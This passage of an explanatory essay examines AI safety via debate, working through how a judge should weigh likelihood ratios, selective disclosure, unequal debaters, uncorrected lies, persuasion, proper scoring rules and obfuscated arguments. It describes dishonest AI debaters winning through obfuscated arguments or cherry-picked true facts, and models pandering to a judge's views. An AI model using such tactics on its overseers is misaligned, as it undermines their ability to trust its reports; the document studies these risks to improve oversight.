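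The model also predicts what the debaters will say. Both can see that the evidence supports 0.94, but both do best by answering 0.5, because the judge will settle on 0.5. A debater who answers 0.94 against an opponent who answers 0.5 receives 0 − 0.44 = −0.44. The debater who answers honestly therefore loses, even though neither debater has said anything false.

A slightly longer debate doesn't help. The table shows the judge's final credence in this claim and in another that has one strong clue for it (likelihood ratio 100) and ten clues against it (likelihood ratio 2 each).

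| Clues each side may show | Twelve clues for, eight against | One strong clue for, ten weak ones against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.09 |

The first claim stays at 0.5 until its opponent runs out of clues. The second starts near certainty and ends up improbable, so short debates favour the side whose evidence is concentrated in a few strong points. Swapping the speaking order would not reveal either problem, because the order of independent clues does not affect the total.

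The judge may be right to report 0.5 for the first claim, because she can't distinguish this debate from one in which eight clues favour the claim and twelve oppose it. If the two situations are equally common, half the claims with tied debates will be true and her verdicts will be calibrated. Calibration on past debates therefore doesn't show that a verdict reflects what the debaters know about a particular claim.

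### What silence tells the judge

The judge in feature debate treats the features she sees as if nobody had chosen them. A shrewder judge would also consider why the debaters showed her these features rather than others.

Suppose a claim is true if at least three of five facts favour it, and each fact independently has a probability of 0.5 of doing so. A lone debater is allowed to show two facts, and shows two favourable ones. A naive judge reasons that the claim is true if at least one of the other three is also favourable, which has a probability of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. But the debater would have shown two favourable facts whenever it had them. At least two facts are favourable in 26 of the 32 possible combinations, and the claim is true in only 16 of those, so the judge's credence should be 16/26, or about 0.62.

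She can do better by dividing the facts into a group of two and a group of three, and asking for two favourable facts from the same group. If the claim is true, at least three facts are favourable, so two of them must share a group and the debater can always comply. If the claim is false, the debater can comply in only four of the 16 possible combinations. Her credence therefore rises to 16/20 = 0.8 if the debater complies, and she knows the claim is false if it can't.

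In economics, *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) studies how to design such rules for a listener who hears two informed debaters with opposite aims. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) considers a single speaker making a request, whose justification depends on two aspects, only one of which the listener can check. Both papers optimise the listener's rule, because what the listener can infer from a fact depends on which facts a speaker could have shown instead.

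Sometimes the judge can infer exactly what a silent debater knows. Suppose a debater has a trial report with a score from 1 to 10, can prove the score, and wants the judge to think it is high. If the judge responded to silence by assuming the average, 5.5, every debater with a score of 6 or more would show its report. Silence would then mean a score between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so debaters with a 4 or a 5 would also show theirs. The argument repeats until only a debater with a score of 1 has nothing to gain by showing its report. Economists call this unravelling.

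Unravelling stops if the debater may have had nothing to show. In the earlier example, a trial reports a benefit with probability 0.7 if a drug works and 0.1 if it doesn't. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and the debater defending the drug doesn't mention a trial. If she knows that the debater would have cited a favourable result, its silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.9, and her credence falls to 0.25. If the debater had only an even chance of knowing about a favourable result and having room to cite it, the ratio is 0.65/0.95, and her credence falls only to 0.41.

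Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. If the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want, she may not need competition. Competition is generally not enough if she is naive or poorly informed, but when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove her need for knowledge and sophistication.

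This last case is the promising one for AI debate, where the judge knows less than the debaters and the debaters' interests are exactly opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the underlying condition as a requirement that somebody wants the facts known, whatever they are. Two debaters with opposite aims meet this condition, because the debater defending the claim wants the judge to see everything if her credence is too low, and the other debater does if it is too high.

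In the example of the five facts, suppose an opponent may also show two facts, and each side has two to show. The judge then sees four of the five. The last fact decides the question, so even a naive judge arrives at the correct credence of 0.5. The opponent's facts correct the judge's overconfidence, but she still doesn't know the last fact.

A debater will bring out all the evidence only if it wants the judge to know it and can prove it to her. The debater with twelve of the twenty clues on its side would gladly show all twenty, but it may show only four. Even a shrewd judge can't infer how many clues each side has left, because both debaters have used all their turns on genuine clues and would have done the same with many more in reserve. The drug that passed ten tests is an easier case, because a single failed test would have won the debate for the opponent. If the judge knows that the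 opponent has seen all the results, she can infer from its silence about failures that there were none.

### Arguments nobody finds

Feature debate gives both debaters a complete view of the world. Real debaters always have partial information, which Kovařík and Carey mention as an extension of their framework. If neither debater finds the study that settles the question, the judge won't see it, even though the debaters have opposed interests. This is especially worrying when both debaters are copies of one model, since they are likely to overlook the same things. In an obfuscated argument, neither debater can feasibly locate the flaw even if both know that one exists.

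A judge can sometimes put a limit on how much the clues she hasn't heard could change her credence. If each debater shows its strongest clues first, no remaining clue is stronger than the last one she heard from that side. Suppose twenty clues bear on a claim, and the eight she has heard leave the odds even. If the last clue from each side had a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the remaining twelve can shift the odds by a factor of at most 1.1¹², or about 3.1, even if they all favor the same side. Her credence after hearing all the evidence would then lie between 0.24 and 0.76. If the last clues still had a ratio of 2, the remaining twelve could shift the odds by a factor of up to 4,096, so she has learned almost nothing about which side the full evidence favors.

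The judge needs to know roughly how many clues exist, and she needs the debaters to lead with their best ones. *Selected Facts* shows that she can't simply assume they will. It models a speaker who wants a receiver to accept a proposal. The receiver wants to accept it only if the average value of several aspects is high enough. In the equilibrium that is best for the speaker, the speaker doesn't always reveal its strongest fact, and the receiver has to allow for the possibility that the speaker is understating its case. The model has only one speaker, though, and an opponent ready to exploit a weak opening might remove the incentive to hold back the strongest fact.

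Debaters may also leave one side undefended if they can choose their own answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked models which side of a question they preferred to argue. When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's view, the models often chose the side that would suit the judge. When they didn't describe the judge, the models rarely abandoned their own view. The researchers then gave the opposing side to the other debater. If the rules instead let both debaters give the same answer, both might choose what the judge already believes, and she would hear no case against it.

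### Debaters of unequal ability

Suppose eight clues favour a claim, eight equally strong ones oppose it, and the debate is long enough to present them all. One debater finds all eight of its clues and the other finds only five. If each clue has a likelihood ratio of 2, the odds are 2³ to 1 in favour of the better debater's side. The judge reports 0.89 if the better debater defends the claim and 0.11 if that debater attacks it, although the sixteen clues together support 0.5.

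A developer can correct for this by holding the debate twice and having the debaters switch sides. In the example, the two verdicts correspond to odds of 8:1 and 1:8, which cancel out. Training a model by having it debate itself also makes the debaters equal in general ability. Neither remedy helps if one side of a question is harder to argue no matter who defends it.

Carro and colleagues measured how much the choice of debater affected the outcome. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. They debated 145 moral questions and matters of opinion that each model had answered consistently, even when the researchers reworded them. In debates where both sides wrote their statements simultaneously and each model argued both positions, o3 won 61% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, 69% against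 GPT-4o and 80% against Gemini.

The position being argued affected the judge's decisions even more than which debater argued it. In the simultaneous debates, the judge made 24 decisions on each question and, on average, chose the same position in about 85% of them. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior beliefs strongly influenced its decisions.

Speaking order also mattered when the debaters spoke in turn. Each pairing had 290 of these debates, and the second speaker won far more than half of them in five of the six pairings. By Kovařík and Carey's test, this is a warning sign, although the judge model may just favour whatever it reads last.

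The experiment's main result was that all four models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had given as their own before the debate. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If a debater argues best for what it believes, and its beliefs are usually right, winning is some evidence of truth. But a debater that believes a false answer would have the same advantage, so the strength of this evidence depends on how accurate the debaters' beliefs are.

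The experiment can't establish that link, because the questions had no correct answers to check the verdicts against. It also doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that debaters arguing for their own beliefs may often have been arguing for what the judge already thought. Many of the questions were easy moral ones, such as whether to claim qualifications one doesn't have, and the judge probably agreed with the debaters about most of those.

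Carro and colleagues gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments by the same debater, one for the debater's own position and one against it. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against that position as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. A judge who scored the quality of each argument could therefore favour a different side from a judge who named the more convincing debater. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their method for identifying a model's beliefs is weak and that human judges might behave differently.

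### False statements and the value of being convinced

Kovařík and Carey's reason for ignoring lies assumes that the opponent recognises a lie and that the judge can check it. Many statements in a real debate, such as a description of an unpublished trial, may fail one of these conditions.

When some lies go uncorrected, every unchallenged report is weaker evidence, including the true ones. Suppose a clue exists with probability 0.7 if a claim is true and 0.35 if it is false, so finding it has a likelihood ratio of 2. The debater reports the clue whether or not it exists, and the opponent exposes half of the invented clues. The judge then hears an unchallenged report with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85 if the claim is true and 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.675 if it is false, so the report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.26. If she starts at even odds, her credence in the claim should rise to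 0.56, but it would rise to 0.67 if she trusted every unchallenged report.

The same reasoning applies to a judge's overall conviction. If a debater can convince her of 95% of the truths it argues for and 90% of the falsehoods, her being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and should move her from even odds to a credence of only 0.51. Her not being convinced is stronger evidence, since it happens with 5% of truths and 10% of falsehoods, and should lower her credence to 0.33. If a much less persuasive debater convinced her of 60% of truths and 10% of falsehoods, the likelihood ratio would be 6, and being convinced should raise her credence to 0.86.

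Persuasive power is therefore harmless only if it helps true claims much more than false ones. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that it may not. The paper predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and says that such systems plausibly will not be reliably truthful. If so, finding an argument convincing would no longer be a good reason to believe its conclusion, a problem the paper calls pervasive undercutting defeat.

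*Sophistry on steroids?* considers some worries about persuasive AI overblown, and cites research in which AI was roughly as persuasive as humans in many contexts. Its main concern is that a few powerful actors could dominate the arguments available to the public. But a comparison with human persuaders doesn't settle whether a judge can trust her conviction, because a debater no more persuasive than a human would still be uninformative if it defended truths and falsehoods equally well.

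An opponent could restore some of the lost information if a persuasive debater exposes falsehoods more easily than it discredits truths. Irving and colleagues hypothesize that it does, which is a claim about the difference between these two success rates rather than the level of either. Researchers can estimate both rates on questions with known answers, but they then have to assume that the rates are similar on the questions debate is meant for, which people can't check.

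Even if every false statement were corrected, debaters could still choose which true ones to present. The forum discussion *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* includes the suggestion that AI persuasion may often work by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest, but offers little support for it. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) examine a related problem mathematically, showing that a debate can reach the correct verdict through individually accurate reports while a debater uses its remaining freedom to influence what else the judge learns. For example, a judge could end a debate with the right credence that a drug works but a misleading impression of how safe it is.

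## What a probability reading assumes about the judge's weighing

Even if the debaters present everything relevant, the judge has to combine it correctly. For independent arguments, the rule is

final odds = starting odds × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ,

where r₁ to rₙ are the likelihood ratios of the arguments she heard. Few judges would do this calculation explicitly, but anyone who reads her number as a probability of truth assumes that it comes out close to the result. That requires a defensible starting credence, a reasonable strength for each argument, an allowance for arguments that overlap, and a judge who isn't swayed by order or wording.

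### The starting credence

A good starting credence usually comes from a base rate, such as the share of similar drugs that turned out to work. Without one, judges will choose different starting credences, though this matters less when the arguments are strong. If the arguments have a combined likelihood ratio of 1,000, judges who start at 0.1 and 0.5 end at 0.991 and 0.999. A judge who doesn't know what starting credence to use could report the combined ratio and let each reader supply one.

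The rules of the debate can also change the judge's starting odds. *How should AI debate be judged?* (Demski 2020) considers a version in which the first debater picks any answer and the second must pick a different one. A capable first debater will take the best answer, so a judge who knows this has reason to favour that answer before hearing any arguments. If first debaters are right nine times out of ten, she should start at 9 to 1 in favour of the first answer, and the second debater needs arguments with a combined ratio above 9 to win. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, replied that debaters could instead argue assigned sides of a yes-or-no question, so that speaking first reveals nothing. Demski agreed that this would greatly reduce his worries, but noted that the honest answer to many complex questions is "it depends".

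People also tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. Irving and colleagues list it among the reasons debate might fail. A judge with this bias counts her starting credence twice in the formula above. Suppose she starts at 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and hears an objection with a likelihood ratio of 1/8. Her odds should fall to 1 to 2, a credence of 0.33. If she treats the ratio as 1/2 because she disbelieves the objection's conclusion, she ends at 2 to 1, or 0.67. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, but that won't help if they all share the belief.

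### The strength of each argument

A likelihood ratio compares two probabilities, and a judge can easily overlook one of them. Suppose 90% of patients would say they feel better after taking a drug that works, and 60% would say so after taking an inactive pill. A patient's report of feeling better then has a likelihood ratio of only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which is weaker support for the drug than the 90% alone suggests. The debater defending the drug has no reason to mention the 60% figure, so the judge depends on the opponent for it.

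Small errors in the same direction add up over many arguments. Ten independent arguments with a ratio of 1.1 take a judge from even odds to a credence of 0.72. If she rates each at 1.3 instead, she ends at 0.93. On a single argument, the same mistake would raise her credence by only about four percentage points. Buhl and colleagues face a related problem in their safety case, because the debate protocol they use works only if small changes in the input probabilities don't much affect the result.

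Some judges may not be able to assess these strengths at all. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters may be able to combine different lines of evidence correctly only if the judge understands probabilistic reasoning. Otherwise, a debater would first have to convince the judge that such reasoning is sound, which might be impossible.

### Arguments that overlap

A debater might offer three arguments for a drug, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the arguments are independent, they take a judge from even odds to 27 to 1, a credence of 0.96. But the debater may have cited a trial, a newspaper report about that trial and an expert who had read it. Once the judge knows the trial's result, the other two arguments add nothing, so her odds should be 3 to 1, a credence of 0.75.

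In general, the ratio for a second argument has to take the first into account:

r₂ = P(second argument, given the first and that the claim is true) / P(second argument, given the first and that the claim is false).

The arguments are independent in the required sense if hearing the first makes no difference to either probability. Two good clues to the same fact usually occur together because both are more common when the fact is true, and that alone does not make the multiplication wrong. The multiplication is wrong when the clues have some further connection, such as a shared source.

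Overlap is often partial. Suppose a trial reports a benefit with probability 0.6 if the drug works and 0.2 if it doesn't, and three reviewers each describe its result correctly nine times out of ten, with independent errors. One reviewer's report of a benefit gives a likelihood ratio of 0.58/0.26, or about 2.2. Multiplying three of these gives about 11, which from even odds is a credence of 0.92. The correct ratio for all three reports together is 2.99, a credence of 0.75, because the reviewers only make it more certain what the trial found. However many reviewers agree, the ratio can't exceed 0.6/0.2, or 3, which is the ratio for the trial result itself.

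A shared source is much harder to notice when it is an assumption. Two teams might run separate trials with different patients and both rely on the same faulty blood test. The judge is unlikely to know this, so she again depends on the opponent. The opponent has a strong incentive to tell her, since one sentence about a common source can discredit several arguments at once.

### Order and wording

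Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the judge's final credence should not depend on which argument came last. But Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that the way debaters present their arguments can shift human judges' verdicts even when the facts stay the same.

Irving and colleagues propose asking the judge for her opinion after each statement. If every new statement still swings her to the other side near the end, the debate isn't working. Such swings don't prove that she is weighing the arguments badly. In the earlier example of five features that each had a 1% chance of being 1, even a perfect reasoner's credence swung until the last feature. A more direct test of weighing is to give several judges the same arguments in different orders, keeping each reply after the statement it answers.

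Long debates also make it harder to allow for overlap between arguments. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements in which a human judge can follow only three at a time. If the arguments are independent, she can keep a running total of the odds and forget the rest. But to allow for overlap, she has to remember what she has already counted. If statements 12 and 90 rely on the same trial, a judge who has forgotten the first will count the trial twice.

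### When one flaw loses the debate

Irving and colleagues' rule that a debater can win by refuting a single point suits a proof, where one false step leaves the conclusion unproved, but not a case built from separate clues. Ten independent clues, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, take a judge from even odds to about 58 to 1, a credence of 0.98. If the opponent completely discredits one clue, the other nine still give about 38 to 1, or 0.97. Her credence should fall by less than one percentage point, but under the rule the debater who offered the clues loses the debate.

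Irving and colleagues say that judges may find the rule unintuitive. If a debater makes one convincing point and one weaker one, and the opponent shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may be tempted to keep believing the convincing one. They propose explicit instructions to deal with this. But a judge who has to report a probability is often right to keep believing the convincing point.

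A flaw can lower the judge's credence by more than the loss of one clue would if it casts doubt on the debater's honesty. If the opponent shows that the debater invented one of the ten clues, the judge may cut the ratio of each of the other nine from 1.5 to 1.1. Her credence then falls to 0.70. If she stops trusting that debater altogether, it returns to 0.5. It should go lower only if the opponent has evidence of its own, or if she thinks debaters invent clues mainly when defending false claims.

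If debaters stated their confidence in each point, as Irving and colleagues suggest, an opponent could attack only the overstated points, but losing the debate over one overstatement would still be disproportionate. A debater who rates all ten clues at 1.5 when one deserves 1.2 claims a credence of 0.983 instead of 0.979. To be safe, the debater might rate every clue at 1.2, and a judge who relied on those ratings would reach a credence of only 0.86. The rules would therefore have to penalise understatement too.

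Irving and colleagues also describe a way to reduce a body of evidence to a single dispute. One debater summarises the evidence, the other challenges any part of the summary, and the debate continues on that part alone. They say this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they aren't sure about other cases. Independent clues meet the condition, because the logarithms of their likelihood ratios add. If a debater overstates the total for 1,024 clues, the total they claim for at least one half must also be too high, and ten halvings lead to a single overrated clue, much as in the debate about counting primes. The judge needs some way to understand which clues each half contains.

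This procedure fails when arguments overlap. Each of the three arguments from one trial does have a likelihood ratio of 3, so every item in the debater's summary is correct and only the total of 27 is wrong. An opponent could win only by challenging the step that combines the items.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a protocol that drops the one-flaw rule. The judge evaluates the entire argument instead of a single point of dispute, and learns during training which norms of debate help her judge accurately. This should make the process less brittle, but some questions take enormous effort to resolve and others may be impossible. The protocol suits a probability reading better, because a debater with nine good clues can still win after the tenth fails, but the judge has to do all the weighing herself.

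### Rulings that train debaters and reports of belief

A judge can also deliberately give a verdict that differs from her credence in the claim. Verdicts are usually used to train the debaters, and a different verdict may be better for training them to be honest. Irving and colleagues say developers can instruct judges to punish misleading behaviour even if this leaves the original question unanswered.

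The obvious policy is for the judge to rule for whichever side seems more likely to be right. Demski calls this policy ideal, but he thinks it trains debaters badly. Early in training, when both debaters argue poorly, catching one in a lie gives little evidence about the question itself, so an honest judge would hardly change her mind and the lie would go almost unpunished. Late in training, she would expect the first debater to have the right answer and would pay little attention to objections. Demski compares this to high-school debating, where judges who voted for the position they believed would usually fail to reward good arguments.

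He illustrates the problem with a long list of numbers and a judge who can add only two at a time. The first debater says the total is 92 and gives no support. The second says it is 91, with 50 in the first half of the list and 41 in the second. The first debater refuses to say which half is wrong, and argues that it is more likely right because it spoke first. The judge can't check any of these figures, so if she rules honestly, she will side with the debater she already trusted. The second debater gains nothing by breaking its answer into parts, although the method relies on debaters doing so.

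A stricter policy is to accept every statement that nobody refutes, as judges of high-school debates do. Demski rejects this because it rewards whoever speaks last. He then considers a rule under which the first debater to say something recognisably false loses, and the judge rules honestly if neither does. This rule doesn't help with the list of numbers, because a debater who never breaks down its answer never says anything the judge can recognise as false.

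Paul Christiano, who helped propose AI debate, answered with a policy that depends on how much time remains. If nobody challenged a statement with N steps remaining, the judge should assume that its speaker could have defended it for N steps. If no time remains, she should rely on her own best guess, so a debater gains nothing from an unsupported assertion at the end. When the debaters disagree about a subclaim, they hold a shorter debate about it, and under the rules that OpenAI used in 2019, the judge decided the whole debate based only on the shorter one. In the list example, the unchallenged 50 and 41 would count as correct, and 91 would win.

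The judge is instructed to presume that an unchallenged statement is true, so her ruling doesn't show how far anyone should trust that statement. If well-trained opponents challenge 95% of false statements and 5% of true ones, the lack of a challenge has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05 = 19 in favor of the statement, which raises a reader's probability from 0.5 to 0.95. If untrained opponents challenge half of each, the ratio is 1, and the lack of a challenge isn't evidence either way. The judge would rule the same way in both cases. Christiano acknowledged that the presumption is false early in training. Even late in training, he thought, the lack of a challenge shows only that neither debater expects to gain much from making one, and he called what a judge can infer from this the open research question.

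He did expect the policy and honest belief to converge. If debate works, the better answer always wins, and a judge who knows this will believe the winner. But he regarded this convergence as a consequence of debate working, not as part of the argument that it works. He also allowed for degrees of confidence. A judge who merely finds the supporting claims plausible when time runs out should prefer "I don't know but I suspect X" to "definitely X", and her doubt then carries over to the main question.

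Kosoy preferred a judge who honestly states a probability p₁ that the first debater's answer is correct and a probability p₂ that the second's is. The first debater would receive p₁ − p₂ and the second p₂ − p₁. To offset the weak training signal early on, developers could first train the debaters on debates between people. Kosoy conceded that as the answers improve, the judge might get used to giving high probabilities and stop scrutinising the arguments.

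*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a similar scheme, in which a judge who is 75% confident in one debater's answer gives that debater a small reward and the other a small penalty. Using the same number to train debaters and to report confidence creates a conflict. Suppose a judge gives the drug a 75% chance of working but discovers that the debater defending it invented a study. If she reports 40% to punish the debater, the training signal may improve, but a reader will conclude that the drug probably doesn't work.

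Judges may also reward things unrelated to the question. *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question* argues that a person who cares about consequences will approve of many things besides a correct answer. For example, a debater might win by warning a doctor about an urgent danger to another patient, and the verdict would then carry no information about the drug.

A judge could avoid these conflicts by giving a ruling for training and a separate credence for readers. She would then need an incentive to report the credence honestly, such as a proper scoring rule.

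### Heuristic estimators

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, asked what a program would have to do to weigh arguments well. They define a *heuristic estimator* as an efficient program that takes a claim φ and a set of arguments π₁ to πₙ, and outputs a best guess at the claim's probability:

P̃(φ, π₁, …, πₙ), a number from 0 to 1.

A program that checks proofs outputs "true" or "false" only when it receives a valid proof or disproof. A heuristic estimator always outputs a number, even before it has received any arguments, and revises it as arguments arrive. Because the number depends on these arguments, an unproved mathematical claim can have a value between 0 and 1, which answers Pollock's complaint that probability treats every theorem as certain. Christiano and colleagues had mathematics in mind, so using the estimator as a model of a debate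 judge extends their idea.

By default, the estimator uses the *presumption of independence*, which means that it multiplies the probabilities of two events unless someone has given a reason to think they are related. For example, it can be used to estimate the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both hold with probability of about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N, and infinitely many in all. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many. Mathematicians have noticed connections between the two events, such as that x + 2 must be odd if x is an odd prime. Together, these connections raise the estimate by about 30%.

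The same reasoning fails for pairs of primes that differ by 1. It again predicts infinitely many such pairs with probability 1, until someone points out that one number in each pair is even, so only 2 and 3 qualify. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the estimator's probabilities account for uncertainty due to chance but not for the possibility that a new argument will overturn the estimate. A judge's credence should account for both, so a judge who reasoned like the estimator could be far too confident after a short debate.

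They list six properties that an estimator of numerical quantities should have. A claim counts as a quantity that is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates, and multiplying a quantity by a constant multiplies its estimate by the same constant.
- For any proof that a quantity is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
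- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or rearranging arguments makes no difference.
- If the arguments give no reason to think that two quantities are related, the estimate of their product is the product of their estimates.

The first two properties guarantee that the estimates for a claim and its negation add up to 1. With more than two possibilities, an estimator that takes the midpoint between the lowest and highest values anyone has proved possible can give probabilities that don't add up to 1. Suppose that A and B are each 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator gives each of the four possible combinations a probability of 1/2, for a total of 2.

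The rule about repetition covers only exact copies, so if a debater presents one trial in three different ways, the estimator receives three different arguments. Christiano and colleagues use a small logical circuit to show what can go wrong. Its inputs are random, and its output is 1 when exactly one of two intermediate values is 1. Treating all the steps as independent gives each intermediate value a probability of 3/8 and the output a probability of 30/64, or about 0.47. But the two values share an input and tend to agree, so the true probability is 1/4.

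The mathematician Terence Tao, whose account of heuristic reasoning they follow, treats events as independent once he has accounted for any known connections between them. In the example of the three reviewers, this means first accounting for what the trial found, then treating the reviewers' mistakes as independent, which gives the correct ratio of 2.99. In an AI debate, presuming independence makes the opponent responsible for pointing out overlap. The judge would multiply three ratios of 3 to get 27 until the opponent told her that they came from one trial. This is reasonable if the opponent knows about the connection and has a turn left to mention it.

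Christiano and colleagues don't require each new argument to improve the estimate, because even a perfect reasoner can't guarantee this. For example, if three unknown numbers are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the valid proof has made the estimate worse. This can happen by chance, but someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find them. With nine such numbers, four +1 and five −1, a debater who proves only the four positive values moves the estimate from 0 to 4, although the true sum is again −1. The judge has weighed every proof correctly, and the estimate is wrong only because the debater selected which values to prove.

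They do ask that a good estimator resist misleading arguments in some cases. Sometimes an argument is so compelling that a large revision would astonish experts, as with the number of twin primes. The estimator should then accept the argument and keep roughly the same estimate, whatever misleading arguments it also receives. With a judge that could do this, an honest debater could settle such questions with one sound argument. It is less clear how the requirement would apply to a question about a new drug, since a real new trial should be able to change the judge's mind.

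In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best attempt, for logical circuits, often produced probability estimates below 0 or above 1.

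## Protocols in which the debaters argue about probabilities

A debate can express a degree of confidence even if the judge only names a winner, as long as the disputed claim includes a probability, such as the claim that a drug has at least a 0.7 probability of working. A doctor who will prescribe the drug only if that probability is at least 0.9 needs one debate, about whether it is. Someone who wants the number itself can hold several debates, starting at 0.5 and halving the remaining range each time. After seven debates the range is less than 0.01 wide. But if each verdict has an independent 90% chance of being right, all seven are right only about 48% of the time.

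### What makes a probability claim true

"The drug works" is true or false regardless of what anyone knows about it. "The probability that the drug works is at least 0.7" could be a claim about a frequency, such as the share of similar drugs that worked, in which case its truth depends on which drugs count as similar. Otherwise it is true or false only relative to somebody's information.

In the earlier example of twelve clues for a claim and eight against it, the debaters' information supports 0.94, but the few clues they may show the judge support only 0.5. So "at least 0.7" is true relative to what the debaters know and false relative to what the judge has heard. It is usually better to judge such a statement by the debaters' information, since people consult them because they know more. But the judge can't see all of that information, so she has to rely on the debate to reveal enough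 of it.

Debaters could also each state a probability and be judged against the outcome. Barnes and Christiano show in *Debate update* why the obvious way of doing this fails. Suppose the honest probability of a claim is 98% and a dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever put more probability on the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

The proposed solution is a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest average score for reporting what she believes. With the logarithmic rule, a debater's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the honest debater reports 98% and the other exaggerates to 99.99%, the exaggerator scores ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, more when the claim is true and ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, less when it is false. On average, exaggerating changes the score by 0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3,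 or about −0.09. Applying the rule requires finding out whether the claim was true, but not whether 98% was the right probability.

### Arguing that nobody can settle the question

The judge in the protocol of Irving and colleagues rewards true and useful information, so a debater may argue that the question can't be settled. This would help in the case of the drug that had passed ten safety tests, where a judge who had to give a probability after four rounds ended at 0.016. A better answer would have been that four rounds were too few to settle the question.

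Whether such an answer is true also depends on whose information it refers to. "Nobody can tell" is false if one expert can, but "this debate can't show it" may be true even if both debaters know the answer. Neither means that the probability is 0.5. If only one in a hundred drugs of a certain kind works and nobody has tested this one, the question of whether it works is unsettled, but the judge's credence that it does should be 0.01.

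A debater who claims ignorance risks losing to an opponent who produces an argument that settles the question. The risk disappears if the judge can't follow that argument or the debate is too short for it. The judge will then reward debaters for raising doubts if he or she accepts ignorance too readily, and for inventing answers if he or she never accepts it.

### Probabilities about the judge

Some protocols avoid these difficulties by defining the probability as how often the judge would give a particular answer. In doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the first debater writes out a complete argument in steps that a person could check, and the second points to a step that is wrong. People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the protocol has a version for judgements that vary at random.

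*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of an AI that reviews research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The AI must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, which requires human judgement. If people would call a certain study flawed 70% of the time, the first debater should write 0.7 beside the step that judges it. The two debaters then generate a random answer together, which is "flawed" with probability 0.7, and the argument continues from there. If the second debater disputes the 0.7, the judge answers the question many times. With 100 independent answers, the share of "flawed" answers will usually be within about five percentage points of the true figure.

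A claim about the probability that a person will call a study "flawed" has a clear meaning and can be tested directly. But a probability of 0.7 here describes how people answer, and it may differ from how likely the study is to be flawed. If everybody overlooks the same flaw, the probability of the answer "flawed" is 0 even though the study is flawed.

In Evan Hubinger's 2020 market-making proposal, one model predicts the probability the judge will assign to a claim after hearing all the arguments, and another is rewarded for supplying arguments that change that prediction. The prediction behaves like a market price. If the judge would assign 0.5 now, but some argument would raise that to 0.9 and no later argument would lower it, a good predictor outputs 0.9 immediately. The prediction settles when no further argument would change it. Because its accuracy is measured against the judge's final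 belief, the model will learn to predict false beliefs if she is easily persuaded of them.

### A hundred steps and one mistake

Doubly-efficient debate requires the first debater to write out the whole argument, which may be far too long for hard questions. If an AI's reasoning has 1,000 steps and each needs another 1,000 to explain to a person, the full argument has a million steps. It takes much less work to write out the original 1,000 steps, let the opponent choose one, and explain only that one. But this works only if the opponent can tell which step to choose.

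In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a difficulty that arose in experiments OpenAI ran in 2019 with human debaters. The questions were physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. An argument stood unless the opponent could show a flaw in it, so a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument, one so large that nobody could find the mistake.

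For example, suppose a very large number is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. A dishonest debater who wants to show that the number is prime divides the range that must contain the smaller factor into a hundred intervals, each equally likely to contain it as far as anyone can tell. The debater then claims, separately for each interval, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that exactly one of these claims is false, but neither knows which.

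Each of the hundred claims deserves a credence of 0.99, but the conclusion depends on all of them, and the probability that all are true is 0. The individual credences don't determine that probability. With the same credences, it would be about 0.37 if the claims were independent, and 0.99 if they were all true or all false together. Pollock's weakest-link rule would also give the argument a strength of 0.99.

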